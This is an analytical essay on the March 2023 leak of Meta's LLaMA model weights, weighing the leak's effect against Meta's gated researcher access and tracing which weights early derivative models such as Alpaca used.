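# How much the 2023 LLaMA leak mattered, compared with Meta's gated researcher access

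## What Meta released, how it leaked, and what a counterfactual claim means

LLaMA, short for Large Language Model Meta AI, is a family of language models that Meta, the owner of Facebook, announced on 24 February 2023. A language model is a program that writes text by repeatedly predicting the next word. Meta gave LLaMA only to researchers whose applications it approved. About a week later, somebody posted the files on a public message board, and Meta could no longer control who had them. Within weeks, laboratories and hobbyists had built many models and tools on top of LLaMA. Some of these people had Meta's approval and others probably did not, so it would be wrong to attribute all of that work to the leak. How much of it was due to the leak depends on what would have happened if the files had stayed with the people Meta sent them to.

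### Weights, base models and fine-tuning

The leaked files were the model's weights. A model like LLaMA consists of a fairly short program and a very long list of numbers, called weights or parameters, that the program uses to turn input text into a prediction. The weights hold everything the model has retained from its training text. During training, a computer predicts each next word in an enormous quantity of text and repeatedly adjusts the weights to make the correct word slightly more likely. LLaMA came in four sizes, with roughly 7, 13, 33 and 65 billion weights. At two bytes per weight, the largest takes up about 130 gigabytes and all four together about 235, though quantization, which stores each weight in fewer bits, can shrink them considerably.

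Training is the expensive part of making a model like LLaMA. *LLaMA* (Touvron, Lavril and colleagues, 2023), the paper in which Meta's researchers described the models, puts the final training run of the largest one at about 1.02 million hours of work by A100s, the data-centre graphics processors (GPUs) then in common use for AI, or about three weeks on 2,048 of them. Shawn Presser, an independent AI researcher who posts online as shawwn, said in a March 2023 interview that an A100 cost around $2 an hour. At that price, the computing cost about $2 million for the largest model and $165,000 for the smallest, before salaries and failed experiments. Anyone who copies the weights gets the trained model without paying for the training. The copy also runs on the holder's own machine, so Meta could not cut off access the way OpenAI can close the account of a ChatGPT user, who relies on OpenAI's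 servers.

LLaMA was a base model, meaning it had been through only this first round of training. It could continue a text but had not been trained specifically to answer questions. Presser compared it to the autocomplete in an e-mail program. A user who wanted an explanation of relativity would get better results by typing the start of one than by asking what relativity was. Turning a base model into something like a chatbot takes fine-tuning, which is further training on a small, chosen set of examples, such as questions paired with good answers, and can be quick. In a single brief experiment, Touvron and colleagues fine-tuned their largest model and raised its score on MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects, from 63.4 to 68.9 per cent.

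Ordinary fine-tuning adjusts every weight, so it needs enough memory for the whole model plus the extra values that training tracks for each weight. LoRA (low-rank adaptation) needs less memory because it leaves the original weights alone and trains a small add-on. Most of a model's weights sit in large matrices. In the smallest LLaMA, many of these are 4,096 by 4,096, or almost 16.8 million numbers each. For a matrix $W$, LoRA learns a correction $BA$, the product of a matrix $B$ (4,096 by $r$) and a matrix $A$ ($r$ by 4,096), and the model then runs with $W + BA$. If $r$ is 8, the correction has 65,536 numbers to train, one for every 256 in the original. This made fine-tuning possible for people with one good GPU. They could also publish an add-on without publishing any of Meta's weights, though anyone who wanted to use it still had to get LLaMA from somewhere.

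### What Meta offered on 24 February 2023

Meta's *Introducing LLaMA* (2023) described the company as "publicly releasing" the models, which was true of only some of the parts. Meta made the paper public and put the inference code, the short program that loads the weights and generates text, on the code-sharing site GitHub. People had to apply for the weights. Meta said it would grant access case by case to academic researchers, people affiliated with organisations in government, civil society and academia, and industrial research laboratories anywhere in the world. A programmer with no institutional affiliation does not obviously fit any of those descriptions.

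According to Meta's repository page, *LLaMA*, an applicant filled in an online form and, once approved, received an e-mail with a signed link, a web address that carries its own authorisation. The applicant pasted the link into a small script, which downloaded the files. Nothing tied the weights to the applicant's computer. After the download, the only restraints were the licence and the applicant's wish to stay on good terms with Meta.

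Meta's *LLaMA LICENSE AGREEMENT* gave licensees personal, revocable permission to use the models for non-commercial research only. It barred commercial, military and surveillance uses of the models, of derivative works and of any text the models produced. Licensees could "reproduce, distribute, and create derivative works" for research, but could not sublicense or assign the rights to anyone else. Under these terms, a university laboratory could clearly build a fine-tuned model and write a paper about it, but it is much less clear whether it could post the model's complete weights for anyone to download.

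People wanted LLaMA because it performed well for its size. The usual comparison was with GPT-3, a model with 175 billion weights that OpenAI introduced in 2020 and never let anyone download. Touvron and colleagues reported that the 13-billion-weight LLaMA, less than a tenth as large, beat GPT-3 on most benchmarks. It scored 46.9 on MMLU, against GPT-3's 43.9. It also won five of the seven common-sense tests with figures for both models, including one by a wide margin (78.1 against 60.5 on yes-or-no questions) and one very narrowly (79.2 against 78.9 on choosing the right ending for a passage), and it narrowly lost the other two. But the original GPT-3 was no longer OpenAI's best model. A later model from the same line scored 77.4 on MMLU, well above even the fine-tuned version of the largest LLaMA. Meta had trained a model of roughly GPT-3's quality that could run on a single GPU, and was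 giving the weights to some people, but it had not caught up with the leading commercial systems.

### The leak, day by day

On 3 March a torrent of the models appeared on 4chan, an anonymous message board, according to The Verge's *Meta’s powerful AI language model has leaked online* (2023), published five days later. Everyone who downloads a torrent also passes pieces of the files on to others, so the owner has no central server to shut down. Analytics India Magazine's *Meta’s LLaMA Leaked to the Public, Thanks To 4chan* names the poster as "llamanon", writing in a thread for chatbot enthusiasts, and puts the post at 9:45 on Thursday evening, Indian time. That would be 2 March, and it was still Thursday in Europe and America, so time zones do not explain the difference. The exact day matters little, but 3 March is the safer date because the magazine is inaccurate elsewhere. It claims that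 even the smallest LLaMA beats GPT-3, although that model scored 35.1 on MMLU.

Somebody then proposed adding the torrent beside Meta's application form on the LLaMA GitHub repository. They did this through a pull request, which lets outsiders suggest changes to a project. According to Analytics India Magazine, the request was titled "save bandwidth by using a torrent to distribute more efficiently". A second request pointed to another set of weights. Anyone who visited the official page to apply could now come across the unofficial route too.

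The fullest first-hand account of the next two days is the interview transcript that Presser published, from questions The Verge put to him on 6 March. He started downloading the torrent, found that it would take more than sixteen hours, and looked through the files that had already arrived. One of them contained a working download link. He believed that Meta had e-mailed this link to the person who leaked the models, and that the leaker had left it in the torrent by accident. Presser used it to download the weights from Meta's servers at 220 megabytes a second. At that speed all four models take about eighteen minutes, which is consistent with his statement that he was experimenting within half an hour. He told people online about the link, and within two hours Meta had shut it off.

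By his account, that was at about two in the morning, apparently on the night of 4 to 5 March. He left a party, copied everything to a storage service that did not charge for downloads, and changed his script to fetch the files from there, which took him ninety minutes. By the time of the interview, his announcement had more than 140,000 views, and he guessed that thousands of people had downloaded the models. Meta had little room to act. Closing the link was the only step it could take entirely by itself, and this interrupted the fast route for an hour and a half while the slow route kept working.

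Presser also used the leaked weights to improve LLaMA's output. For several days, people on Twitter had been calling the model a dud because it rambled and repeated itself. Presser blamed the default settings in Meta's example code, which, among other problems, did nothing to discourage repetition. He changed them, and in his judgement the results came close to GPT-3's. The code had been public since February, but testing a change to it required the weights. An approved researcher might well have found the same fix a few days later.

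The Verge spoke to several researchers who had downloaded the leaked copy and considered it genuine. One of them, Matthew Di Ferrante, compared it with the version Meta was distributing and found that the two matched. Meta would not answer The Verge's questions about where the leak came from. Presser did not believe that a Meta employee was behind it, and thought the company could identify the leaker by checking the leaked link against the links it had sent out.

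Meta's lawyers and agents tried to get the copies taken down. Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for download, keeps a public log of the legal demands it receives, which includes a notice from Meta about LLaMA dated 6 March. In *Legal issue(s)*, osanseviero warned users of one affected page, on the company's behalf, that Meta considered the material an unauthorised distribution of its property. Vice's *Facebook’s Powerful Large Language Model Leaks Online* quotes nearly the same words but attributes them to GitHub. This appears to be a mistake, since the notice had been shared by Hugging Face's chief executive. On 20 March, a firm acting for Meta (2023) sent GitHub a copyright notice against Presser's repository. Because the notice alleged that most copies of the repository also infringed, GitHub applied it to the whole network of 403 repositories. By then the torrent had been in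 circulation for seventeen days. Presser described the repository as offering a script that fetched the weights from elsewhere, so removing it did not remove the weights themselves.

Meta neither confirmed nor denied much in public. A spokesperson told Vice that "some have tried to circumvent the approval process" and that the company still believed its release strategy balanced responsibility and openness. In *Meta's large language model leak awakens debate over open or closed A.I*, published in Fortune, Guzman (2023) reported that Meta would not give up its open research practices. Meta kept its approval process, and people continued to apply for access while the same files circulated outside it.

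### What it means to say the leak caused something

A statement such as "the leak led to an explosion of new models" is a counterfactual claim. It compares what happened with what would have happened otherwise, so it has no definite meaning until the writer specifies the alternative. For LLaMA there are two natural alternatives, and writers on the subject easily switch between them.

Let $A$ be everything people did with LLaMA and models like it in the months after February 2023. Let $N$ be what they would have done if Meta had kept LLaMA to itself, and $G$ what they would have done if Meta had offered it to approved researchers and the weights had not leaked. The release effect, $A - N$, is the difference made by Meta giving LLaMA to anyone outside the company. The leak effect, $A - G$, is the difference made by the weights becoming public. The leak effect is part of the release effect,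 because nobody outside Meta could have leaked a model that Meta had not sent out. The rest of the release effect, $G - N$, is the work that gated access alone would have produced.

If a university group had Meta's approval and trained its model on the official files, that model belongs in both $G$ and $A$, so it cancels out of the leak effect however famous it became. The common error is to attribute every model built on LLaMA after 3 March to the leak. A smaller error is to treat $N$ as zero, because some of the same people would have spent that spring fine-tuning something else if LLaMA hadn't existed.

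$G$ also covers at least three distinct possible histories, because nobody knows how the gate would have fared.

**Without the leak, access might have stayed gated until Llama 2.** Meta announced Llama 2, free for research and commercial use, on 18 July 2023, 137 days after the torrent (Meta, 2023). If nothing else had opened in the meantime, the leak could have put people ahead by at most those 137 days. The leak may also have affected the release date. The New York Times (2023) described a furious argument among Meta's executives in early 2023 over caution and speed. Without the leak, the cautious side could have won and Llama 2 could have come later or under tighter terms. Meta could equally have opened up sooner, without the embarrassment of a leak.

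**The weights do not leak in March but do some weeks later.** This possibility deserves more weight than it usually gets. The New York Times put the number of outside researchers who received LLaMA at 4,000, and any of them could copy the files. If each independently had a one-in-a-thousand chance of passing them on before the summer, the probability that none did would be $0.999^{4000}$, or about 2 per cent. At one in ten thousand, it would be 67 per cent. Nobody knows the true chance per researcher. Traceable links must have lowered it, but the weights got out within about a week, which suggests that it was not tiny. If a later leak was likely anyway, the leak of 3 March brought public access forward by weeks.

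**Meta approves nearly everyone.** In this scenario, Meta still requires an application, but a hobbyist who fills in the form gets a link. The evidence on how strict Meta was is mixed. Presser spoke of hand-picked engineers and groups. *Runaway LLaMA*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, mentions a software engineer and 4chan user who said that his own copy was a legitimate download, and members of the Senate Subcommittee on Privacy, Technology, & the Law (2023) later pressed Meta on what it had done to prevent abuse. By July, Meta had counted more than 100,000 requests for access. With 4,000 recipients, the implied approval rate of one in twenty-five is unreliable, because the 4,000 may describe only the early rounds and many of the requests must have arrived after the leak made LLaMA famous. The approval rate for an unaffiliated applicant in, say, April 2023 is unknown.

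The answer depends on which of these histories is chosen, as a hypothetical example shows. Two people, one in a university laboratory and the other at home, each decide to make a chess tutor by fine-tuning the smallest LLaMA, which takes two weeks once they have the weights. Both get the weights from a leaked copy on 5 March and finish on 19 March. The laboratory had also applied to Meta, and its approval arrives on 10 March. Without the leak, it would have started then and finished on 24 March, so the leak saved it five days. If the approval had come on 1 March, the leak would have saved it no time.

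The hobbyist has no university address, and suppose that Meta, applying its stated terms, turns the application down. Without the leak, the chess tutor waits for whichever other route opens first: a change of heart at Meta, a later leak, a copy from a friend, or another company's model that is good enough for chess. For any builder the leak effect is this delay,

$$\text{delay} = \max\bigl(0,\ \min(t_1, t_2, \dots) - t_{\text{leak}}\bigr),$$

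where $t_{\text{leak}}$ is the day the builder got the leaked weights and $t_1, t_2, \dots$ are the days on which the other routes would have opened to that person. With an imaginary second leak on 14 April, and an imaginary approval on 26 March in the history where Meta says yes to almost everybody, the figures come out as follows.

| If there had been no leak in early March | Laboratory's delay | Hobbyist's delay |
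|---|---|---|
| Gate holds until Llama 2 on 18 July | 5 days | 135 days |
| Gate holds, then leaks on 14 April | 5 days | 40 days |
| Meta approves nearly everyone | 5 days | 21 days |

The laboratory's figure is the same in every row because its earliest other route is always its own approval. The hobbyist's figure varies more than sixfold, and an adequate substitute would reduce it further. If a comparable model from another company had become free to download on 1 June, the hobbyist's figure in the first row would fall from 135 days to 88. Arguments about the leak effect are therefore mostly about how long people outside the institutions Meta had in mind would have had to wait.

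Delay is an imperfect measure of the leak's effect. Some projects would never have happened if they had been delayed. A hobbyist with a free fortnight and some enthusiasm in March may have neither in July, in which case the leak decided whether the chess tutor existed at all. Projects can also depend on one another. If the hobbyist writes a program that makes LLaMA easier to run, and the laboratory uses it, then some of the hobbyist's 135-day delay would also have delayed the laboratory, even though it had the weights all along. Finally, the leak gave people the files but no rights to them. A company that wanted to sell a product built on LLaMA had no more right to do so on 4 March than on 2 March, so a law-abiding business had to wait for the first good model with a commercial licence.

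The source of a builder's copy also does not settle whether the leak mattered. A researcher with Meta's approval might still have used an unofficial re-upload because somebody had already converted it to a more convenient format. That researcher would count as a user of the leaked weights, even though the leak saved them perhaps an afternoon of work.

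## Three views of how much the leak mattered

People who have tried to explain the burst of new models in the spring of 2023 hold roughly three views. Some credit the leak, and others credit Meta's decision to send the weights to outside researchers at all, which would make most of the boom part of $G - N$, the work that gated access alone would have produced. A third group thinks that sending out the files made a leak so certain that it makes no sense to separate the two. Few of these writers have defended their view against the others. Most were writing about something else, such as business strategy or Meta's responsibility for misuse, and several used "release" and "leak" interchangeably.

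### The leak opened the field

The best-known statement of this view is a memo by Luke Sernau, a senior software engineer at Google. He posted it on an internal system in early April 2023, and colleagues shared it thousands of times, according to the Bloomberg report *‘We have no secret sauce’* (Love, Metz and Alba, 2023). The consulting firm SemiAnalysis published the text on 4 May in *Google "We Have No Moat, And Neither Does OpenAI"* (Patel and Ahmad, 2023). Sernau argued that neither Google nor OpenAI had a lasting advantage, or moat, over the many people building on freely available models, and he advised Google to publish the weights of some small models of its own.

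His history of the boom starts with the leak. At the beginning of March, he wrote, the open-source community got its "first really capable foundation model", meaning a large general-purpose model that others can adapt, and "suddenly anyone is able to experiment". He listed nine developments between 12 March and 15 April. The first was a version of LLaMA that ran, very slowly, on a Raspberry Pi, a computer the size of a credit card. The last was a chatbot that human judges preferred to ChatGPT 48.3 per cent of the time.

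Sernau never compared the leak with gated access, because his subject was Google's competitors. But his memo contains most of what such an argument needs:

1. Before March 2023, people outside the big companies had no language model good enough to be worth much effort.
2. Once they had LLaMA, cheap methods let individuals improve it. A LoRA add-on cost about $100 and usually took less than a day to train, so "one person, an evening, and a beefy laptop" could do work that had once taken a major research organisation.
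3. Many of the new ideas came from "ordinary people". Licences hold them back less than they hold back companies, since hardly anyone prosecutes an individual for personal use.
4. The improvements accumulate. One person can train a model to follow instructions, and the next can add dialogue or the use of tools on top, without starting again.

The conclusion is that opening LLaMA to everybody produced much more, and much sooner, than a list of approved researchers would have. Shawn Presser, who ran the fast download mirror, supports the first premise. He had helped start EleutherAI, a non-profit laboratory that builds open models, and he judged LLaMA "much better than previous open source model releases". The fourth premise is the most important to the argument because, if it is true, hobbyists' work could speed up even laboratories that already had Meta's approval.

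The dates in Sernau's timeline do not help to separate the effect of the leak from that of Meta's gated release. The first development on his list came nine days after the leak and sixteen days after Meta's announcement. A laboratory that received its files from Meta at the end of February would also have had results in mid-March. Some of the dates also appear to be off by a week or more, which matters because the leak and Meta's announcement were only a week apart. Sernau put the program that made LLaMA usable on a MacBook at 18 March, but a blogger had described using it a week earlier. He put Vicuna, a chatbot from a group of universities, at 19 March, but the announcement he linked to has 30 March in its web address.

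He also compared LLaMA with Stable Diffusion, an image generator whose weights became public in August 2022. People built interfaces, marketplaces and new features around it that never appeared for Dall-E, OpenAI's closed equivalent. This is good evidence that downloadable weights lead to more experimentation than a service run on a company's own servers. But it compares public weights with weights that no outsider could have, so it is evidence about the release effect. Estimating the leak effect requires comparing public weights with weights that a few thousand outsiders already have.

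Two other passages in the memo suggest a more modest effect. Sernau expected people to move from the leaked weights to "truly open models" as those improved, but the point, he wrote, was that "they don't have to wait". On this account, the size of the leak's effect depends on how long people would otherwise have waited. He also wrote that the community was "no longer dependent on LLaMA" once the company Cerebras published models that it had trained from scratch, which it did on 28 March, 25 days after the leak. Sernau said that these models easily beat earlier imitations of GPT-3, not that they were as good as LLaMA, so the wait for a comparable model may have been much longer.

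Patel and Ahmad stressed that the memo was one employee's opinion and said they disagreed with it. Roth reports in *That Google memo about having 'no moat' in AI was real* that Demis Hassabis, the head of DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, confirmed a couple of months later that the memo was genuine. Hassabis also disagreed with its forecast that open models would outpace Google. Sernau's account of what started the boom in March could still be right even if that forecast was wrong.

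On 11 March 2023, the programmer and blogger Simon Willison wrote of the leaked weights, "So they're in the wild now", and pictured thousands of hackers finding out what they could do with a GPT-3-class model on their own machines. In *Large language models are having their Stable Diffusion moment*, Willison (2023) explained that he had been waiting for a model that was easy to run on his own hardware, good enough to be useful, and open enough to tinker with. Dozens of earlier open models had failed on at least one count. He credited the change to the combination of LLaMA and a new program for running it on a laptop. He mentioned that the files had got out through a torrent, but he did not ask whether approved researchers could have done the same things without it.

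Willison also expected the effect to be limited. He thought that unless Meta relaxed its licence, LLaMA would probably only prove that local language models were feasible, and people would build on somebody else's fully open model. In *Leaked Google document*, his May discussion of Sernau's memo, Willison (2023) described the innovation "following the release of Meta's LLaMA model in March". The model leaked in March, but Meta had released it in February.

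Other writers often cited for this view blur the two events in the same way. In *Open-Source LLMs*, the security researcher Bruce Schneier and Jim Waldo mentioned Meta's release and the leak in consecutive clauses, then described programmers "immediately" improving the model. Love and colleagues credited the leak with "jump-starting progress on generative AI in open-source forums", but dated it to February. The Decoder, in *Someone at Google thinks open-source AI is winning the race*, also linked the flood of new ideas to the leak, but only when summarizing Sernau. These accounts show that the story was widely believed by early summer, but they add little independent evidence that it is true.

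### The release did the work

Nobody has argued for crediting Meta's own release the way Sernau argued for crediting the leak. Douwe Kiela, an adjunct professor at Stanford who had been an AI researcher at Facebook and head of research at Hugging Face, came closest. "As soon as the LLaMA model came out, the race was on," he told The Stanford Daily, a student newspaper, in *How Stanford researchers attempted to make a new ChatGPT* (2 April 2023). He was explaining why Alpaca, a chatbot that Stanford researchers had made by fine-tuning the smallest LLaMA, had attracted so much attention. He said somebody was going to be the first to train LLaMA to follow instructions, and the Alpaca team did it first.

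Kiela did not contrast the release with the leak in the interview. "Came out" fits the release on 24 February better than the leak on 3 March, but he could easily have meant both when looking back in April. He was not defending Meta's gate either, since he also said that one of the safest ways forward was to keep the technology from being "in too few hands". His remark does support the narrower point that losing any one group would have delayed the next step only slightly if several groups could see it and were racing to take it.

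Meta's own account, *The Llama Ecosystem* (September 2023), also starts with the release. It looks back over the seven months since "we released Llama 1" and reports more than 30 million downloads of Llama-based models through Hugging Face, 10 million of them in the previous 30 days. Meta had sent takedown notices over the leaked copies, so it had an obvious reason to start with the release. The download total cannot show what the gated release achieved, because it also includes models built on Llama 2, which Meta had opened up in July.

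Still, the facts support a good argument for the release. Three of the nine developments in Sernau's list were university chatbots: Alpaca from Stanford, Vicuna, and Koala from Berkeley. They were among the most closely watched models that spring, and university researchers were the people Meta had said it would approve. Their makers did not need to invent much. Tatsunori Hashimoto, an assistant professor on the Alpaca team, told The Stanford Daily that the model's training data was "just a combination of known ideas". He also said that much of Alpaca's performance came from LLaMA, so the base model was "still a key bottleneck".

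The costs also support this view. Alpaca cost less than $600 to make, while the computing for even the smallest LLaMA model cost about $165,000. Meta had already paid for that training and was sharing the weights with laboratories. If any competent laboratory with the weights would have taken the obvious next step of fine-tuning them into a chatbot within weeks, the well-known chatbots would have appeared at about the same time without the leak.

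The argument works less well for what people did with those chatbots afterwards. By early April more than 2,400 GitHub users had copied Alpaca's code. The code could not produce a working model without LLaMA's weights, and it seems unlikely that all those users had Meta's approval. LoRA add-ons would not have helped users without approval, since those need the original weights too. If the weights had not leaked, Alpaca would have been a method, a dataset and a demonstration website that Stanford closed on 21 March, and only people Meta had approved could have run the model themselves.

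Being at a university also did not guarantee access. An eligible laboratory might not have applied, might still have been waiting for an answer, or might have taken the leaked copy because it was quicker. The makers' affiliations make it plausible that Meta's release was enough for the famous models, but do not show which files the makers used.

### The gate was bound to fail

A third group of writers would say that this comparison is artificial. Weights are ordinary files, and Meta sent them to a large number of people and relied on every one of them not to share them. Someone was always going to pass them on. If that is right, Meta could not realistically have given LLaMA to thousands of researchers and kept it among them, and Meta caused the leak's effects by sending the files out.

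The premise about files comes from Seger, Dreksler and colleagues (2023), whose paper *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* covers the dangers of publishing the weights of future, more capable models. In a footnote they wrote that "we should expect model weight leaks to be frequent", because weights come in fairly small files, usually under 256 gigabytes, that people can share easily and untraceably. Their example was LLaMA, whose four sizes together fit under that limit.

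"Untraceably" needs some qualification, since the leaker left a personal download link in the torrent. But a more careful person would have removed the link, and the weights themselves probably did not identify the leaker. Di Ferrante's comparison suggested that the leaked copy matched Meta's version exactly. If it did, Meta had not put a different hidden mark in each recipient's files.

Seger and colleagues, though, treated release and leak as separate events. They distinguished models that anyone can download from "gated" ones that only selected people can, a distinction that would have little practical use if every gated model leaked immediately. They recommended looking for ways to give access without handing over files. A researcher might, for example, send requests to a model on the company's servers without receiving the weights. Their recommendation supports the view that gated downloads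 leak easily, but leaves open how long a particular model will go without leaking.

The strongest version comes from Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley, the senior members of the Senate Subcommittee on Privacy, Technology, & the Law. They wrote to Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, on 6 June 2023. They put the word "leak" in quotation marks and said that the full model had appeared on BitTorrent "regrettably, but predictably". They wrote that Meta "should have known that LLaMA would be broadly disseminated". They asked how many researchers Meta had approved, and whether it had considered letting researchers use the model only through Meta's own servers.

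The senators were mainly concerned with blame, which is different from causation. A shopkeeper who leaves the door unlocked overnight may reasonably be held partly responsible for a burglary, but the stock is lost only if a burglar comes. Even if Meta was careless, the leak could still have had large effects of its own.

Sernau took a similar view of the leak's likelihood, heading his memo's entry for 3 March "The Inevitable Happens". This is hard to reconcile with how others have used the memo. If a leak was inevitable, the one on 3 March made a difference only until another would have happened.

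Another reason to think that gated access hardly mattered is that Meta may have granted it easily. The Decoder, in *Meta's LLaMA leak*, suggested in March that "the leak itself may not be the big story", because numerous people on Reddit had said that Meta gave access without asking many questions. If so, the leak mostly helped people who could have got the model by applying. The evidence is thin, since people who got access easily may be more likely to mention it than people still waiting for a reply. Still, it makes it risky to assume that everybody without a university address was shut out.

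### OPT-175B, a gate that lasted longer

After the leak, a Meta spokesperson said the company had shared LLaMA in a way "consistent with how we have shared previous large language models", according to Computing's *Meta's large language model LLaMA leaks online*. The obvious precedent was OPT-175B, a model the same size as GPT-3. OPT-175B is the best available test of the claim that this kind of gated access is bound to fail.

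Meta announced OPT-175B on 3 May 2022 in *Democratizing access to large-scale language models with OPT-175B* (2022). It was the largest of a family of eight models, and *GPT-Free*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, described its performance as comparable to GPT-3's. As with LLaMA, the licence was non-commercial and approved applicants received a download link. In an update on 26 July, Meta (2022) reported that more than 4,500 people and institutions had asked for access. It had granted access to 668 entities, roughly one in seven, in 49 countries, including about 300 universities and 80 industrial laboratories. Meta gave priority to applicants with earlier publications, an institutional e-mail address and a detailed research plan, and staff checked each request by hand before sending a link.

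OPT-175B apparently had not leaked when LLaMA did, ten months after that announcement. But by about October 2023, the Hugging Face user Neko-Institute-of-Science had posted a converted copy of the full weights as *OPT-175B-NumPy*. The uploader's notes, *OPT 175B NumPy*, describe doing the conversion at home, using about 600 gigabytes of hard disk in place of memory. About a year later, the page had six likes.

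So gated access with hundreds of recipients can last most of a year without a leak, which is longer than the senators' "predictably" would suggest. One reason is that OPT-175B had fewer recipients than LLaMA. If each recipient had a one-in-a-thousand chance of leaking the model, LLaMA would have had only a 2 per cent chance of not leaking, while OPT-175B, with 668 recipients, would have had about a 51 per cent chance. The comparison is rough, because a single university on the OPT list could have had many people with access. Still, OPT-175B's record need not surprise someone who thinks gated access is fragile.

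Low demand was probably the more important reason. At two bytes per weight, OPT-175B takes up 350 gigabytes, so just holding it requires at least five of the largest A100s. LLaMA's 13-billion-weight version ran on one. ChatGPT, which made millions of people curious about language models, came out at the end of November 2022. For most of OPT-175B's first year, few people without approved access had both a reason to want the files and a machine that could run them. The six likes suggest that this had not changed much by the time a copy was public.

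OPT-175B also gives only limited support to the people who credit the leak, again because of its size. Hundreds of institutions had its weights, but no leak followed for months, nor did anything like the boom of spring 2023. This shows that gated access alone does not guarantee a boom, but it is much weaker evidence of what gated access to LLaMA would have produced. Laboratories that could fine-tune a small LLaMA for a few hundred dollars could not have done the same with a model twenty-five times as large.

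### Whether the leak made companies less willing to share

Treating the release and the leak as one event also overlooks a possible harm from the leak. Stella Biderman, the director of EleutherAI, objected to the leak at the time, although her own laboratory publishes its models openly. She told The Verge that if people did not respect good-faith attempts to share technology, they would create a more adversarial relationship with researchers and "make it harder for people to release things". On this view, gated access is partly an agreement, and breaking it gives some people a model now at the risk that companies offer less to everybody later. Any such loss counts as a negative part of the leak effect.

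Meta, at least, did not behave as Biderman feared. According to Computing, it kept sharing LLaMA with approved researchers after the leak. Confino (2023) reported in *Mark Zuckerberg just made Meta’s A.I. models open source* that Meta released its next major language model, Llama 2, on looser terms than the leaked one. Biderman may still be partly right. Meta might have done the same or more without the leak, and other companies could take the hostile letter that two senators sent Meta over the leak as a warning.

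Any effect on those other companies is hard to detect, because some were already becoming more secretive for commercial reasons. The Decoder, citing the Washington Post, reported that ChatGPT's success had led Jeff Dean, Google's head of AI, to tell staff in February 2023 that they could publish research only after it had gone into a product. Since this happened before the leak, later secrecy at Google is weak evidence for Biderman's prediction.

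### The questions that divide the three views

Much of the disagreement comes down to matters of fact:

- Which copies of the weights did people use? The case for the release depends on the well-known chatbots having come from Meta's own files, or from laboratories that would soon have had them. Each important derivative whose makers had no other source strengthens the case for the leak.
- Did running LLaMA on home computers depend on public weights? An approved researcher could in principle have written the same programs. But if the people who actually wrote them had only leaked copies, a gate that held would have deprived the laboratories of useful tools as well.
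- Did the leak cause the rise in activity among developers? Activity was bound to rise after a good new model appeared, and the leak came only a week later. A chart that climbs through March is what all three views would predict, so the useful evidence is about who was active and what they were building on.
- How soon would an adequate substitute have arrived? Sernau's remark about Cerebras implies 25 days, while the wait for Llama 2 was 137. If the true figure is near the low end, the leak mattered much less, even for people with no hope of Meta's approval.
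- Whom did the gate keep out? If Meta approved almost everyone who asked, the leak changed little for anybody willing to fill in a form. If it was strict, it kept out hobbyists with good ideas and also people who wanted a model without safeguards for spam or harassment, and the leak let in both.

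## Which weights the first derivative models used

The university teams behind Alpaca, Vicuna and Koala announced their models in detail in spring 2023, including the cost of renting the GPUs, but none explained how it had obtained LLaMA. The clearest evidence of which copy developers used comes from two individuals, Eric J. Wang and Eric Hartford. Both published the commands they used to train their models, and those commands download an unofficial re-upload of LLaMA.

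In the table, "eligible" means that the makers fitted a category Meta had announced, such as academic researchers or industrial laboratories, whether or not Meta had approved them. To stay within Meta's licence, many teams published only the difference between their model's weights and LLaMA's, so people needed their own copy of LLaMA to recover the model.

| Model | Published in 2023 | Makers | Eligible? | Source of the LLaMA weights | Form of publication |
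|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca | 13 March | Stanford University | Yes | Not explained | Data, code and a short-lived demo; later a weight difference |
| Alpaca-LoRA | 13–14 March | Eric J. Wang, a Stanford graduate | Doubtful | Unofficial re-upload | Code and a LoRA add-on |
| GPT4All | Late March | Nomic AI, a company | Arguable | Not explained, though the makers mention the leak | LoRA add-on and a complete compressed model |
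| Vicuna | 30 March | Berkeley, Carnegie Mellon, Stanford, UC San Diego and MBZUAI in Abu Dhabi | Yes | Not explained | Code and a weight difference |
| Koala | 3 April | University of California, Berkeley | Yes | Not explained | Code and a weight difference |
| OpenAssistant's LLaMA model | April | Volunteers organised by LAION, a German non-profit | Arguable | Unclear | A form of weight difference |
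| LLaVA | April | University of Wisconsin–Madison, Microsoft and Columbia | Yes | Same as Vicuna, its starting point | Code and a weight difference |
| WizardLM | April | Researchers at Microsoft and colleagues | Yes | Unclear | Code and a weight difference |
| Unfiltered WizardLM | May and June | Eric Hartford, an individual developer | Doubtful | Unofficial re-upload | Complete weights |
| Guanaco | May | University of Washington | Yes | Unclear | LoRA add-ons |

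### Alpaca

Five doctoral students and three faculty members at Stanford announced Alpaca on 13 March, seventeen days after Meta announced LLaMA and ten days after the leak. Taori, Gulrajani and colleagues wrote in *Alpaca* that a university faced two obstacles in building a model that follows instructions. It needed a strong base model, which LLaMA provided, and good examples to train that model on.

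To generate the examples, the Stanford Alpaca team used text-davinci-003, a commercial OpenAI model that already followed instructions well. They started from 175 human-written pairs of instructions and answers. Willison (2023) explained in *Stanford Alpaca, and the acceleration of on-device large language model development* that in each request, the team asked the model for a list of twenty varied tasks, gave three of the human-written ones as the start of the list, and let the model continue. Repeating this produced 52,000 different instructions with answers for less than $500.

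Fine-tuning the smallest LLaMA on these examples took three hours on eight A100s and cost less than $100. The five students then compared answers from Alpaca and text-davinci-003 without knowing which model had written each one. They preferred Alpaca's answer 90 times and the OpenAI model's 89 times. This was a small test with the authors as judges, and Alpaca made plain mistakes, such as giving Dar es Salaam as the capital of Tanzania. But many people had wondered how difficult and expensive it would be to make LLaMA follow instructions, and Willison wrote that day that Alpaca had answered that question for him.

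Taori and colleagues published the examples and code immediately but held back the model's weights. They had asked Meta for guidance on releasing the weights, both for Alpaca and for fine-tuned versions of the larger LLaMA models. In the meantime, anybody could try Alpaca on a website, where the team filtered harmful content and watermarked the output so that others could detect it. The team closed the site after eight days, citing hosting costs and inadequate filters. It later published the difference between Alpaca's weights and LLaMA's, with instructions that begin by converting "Meta's released weights".

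None of this establishes where the team got its copy of LLaMA. Taori and colleagues thanked Meta's researchers for "training and releasing" the models, but they might have done so whichever copy they used. The team's request to Meta about publishing its model is better evidence, because asking would have been an odd risk if it had trained the model on torrented weights. The team also belonged to a well-known academic research centre, the kind of applicant Meta had said it wanted. It therefore more likely used an approved copy, although it could have started with leaked files while it waited for approval.

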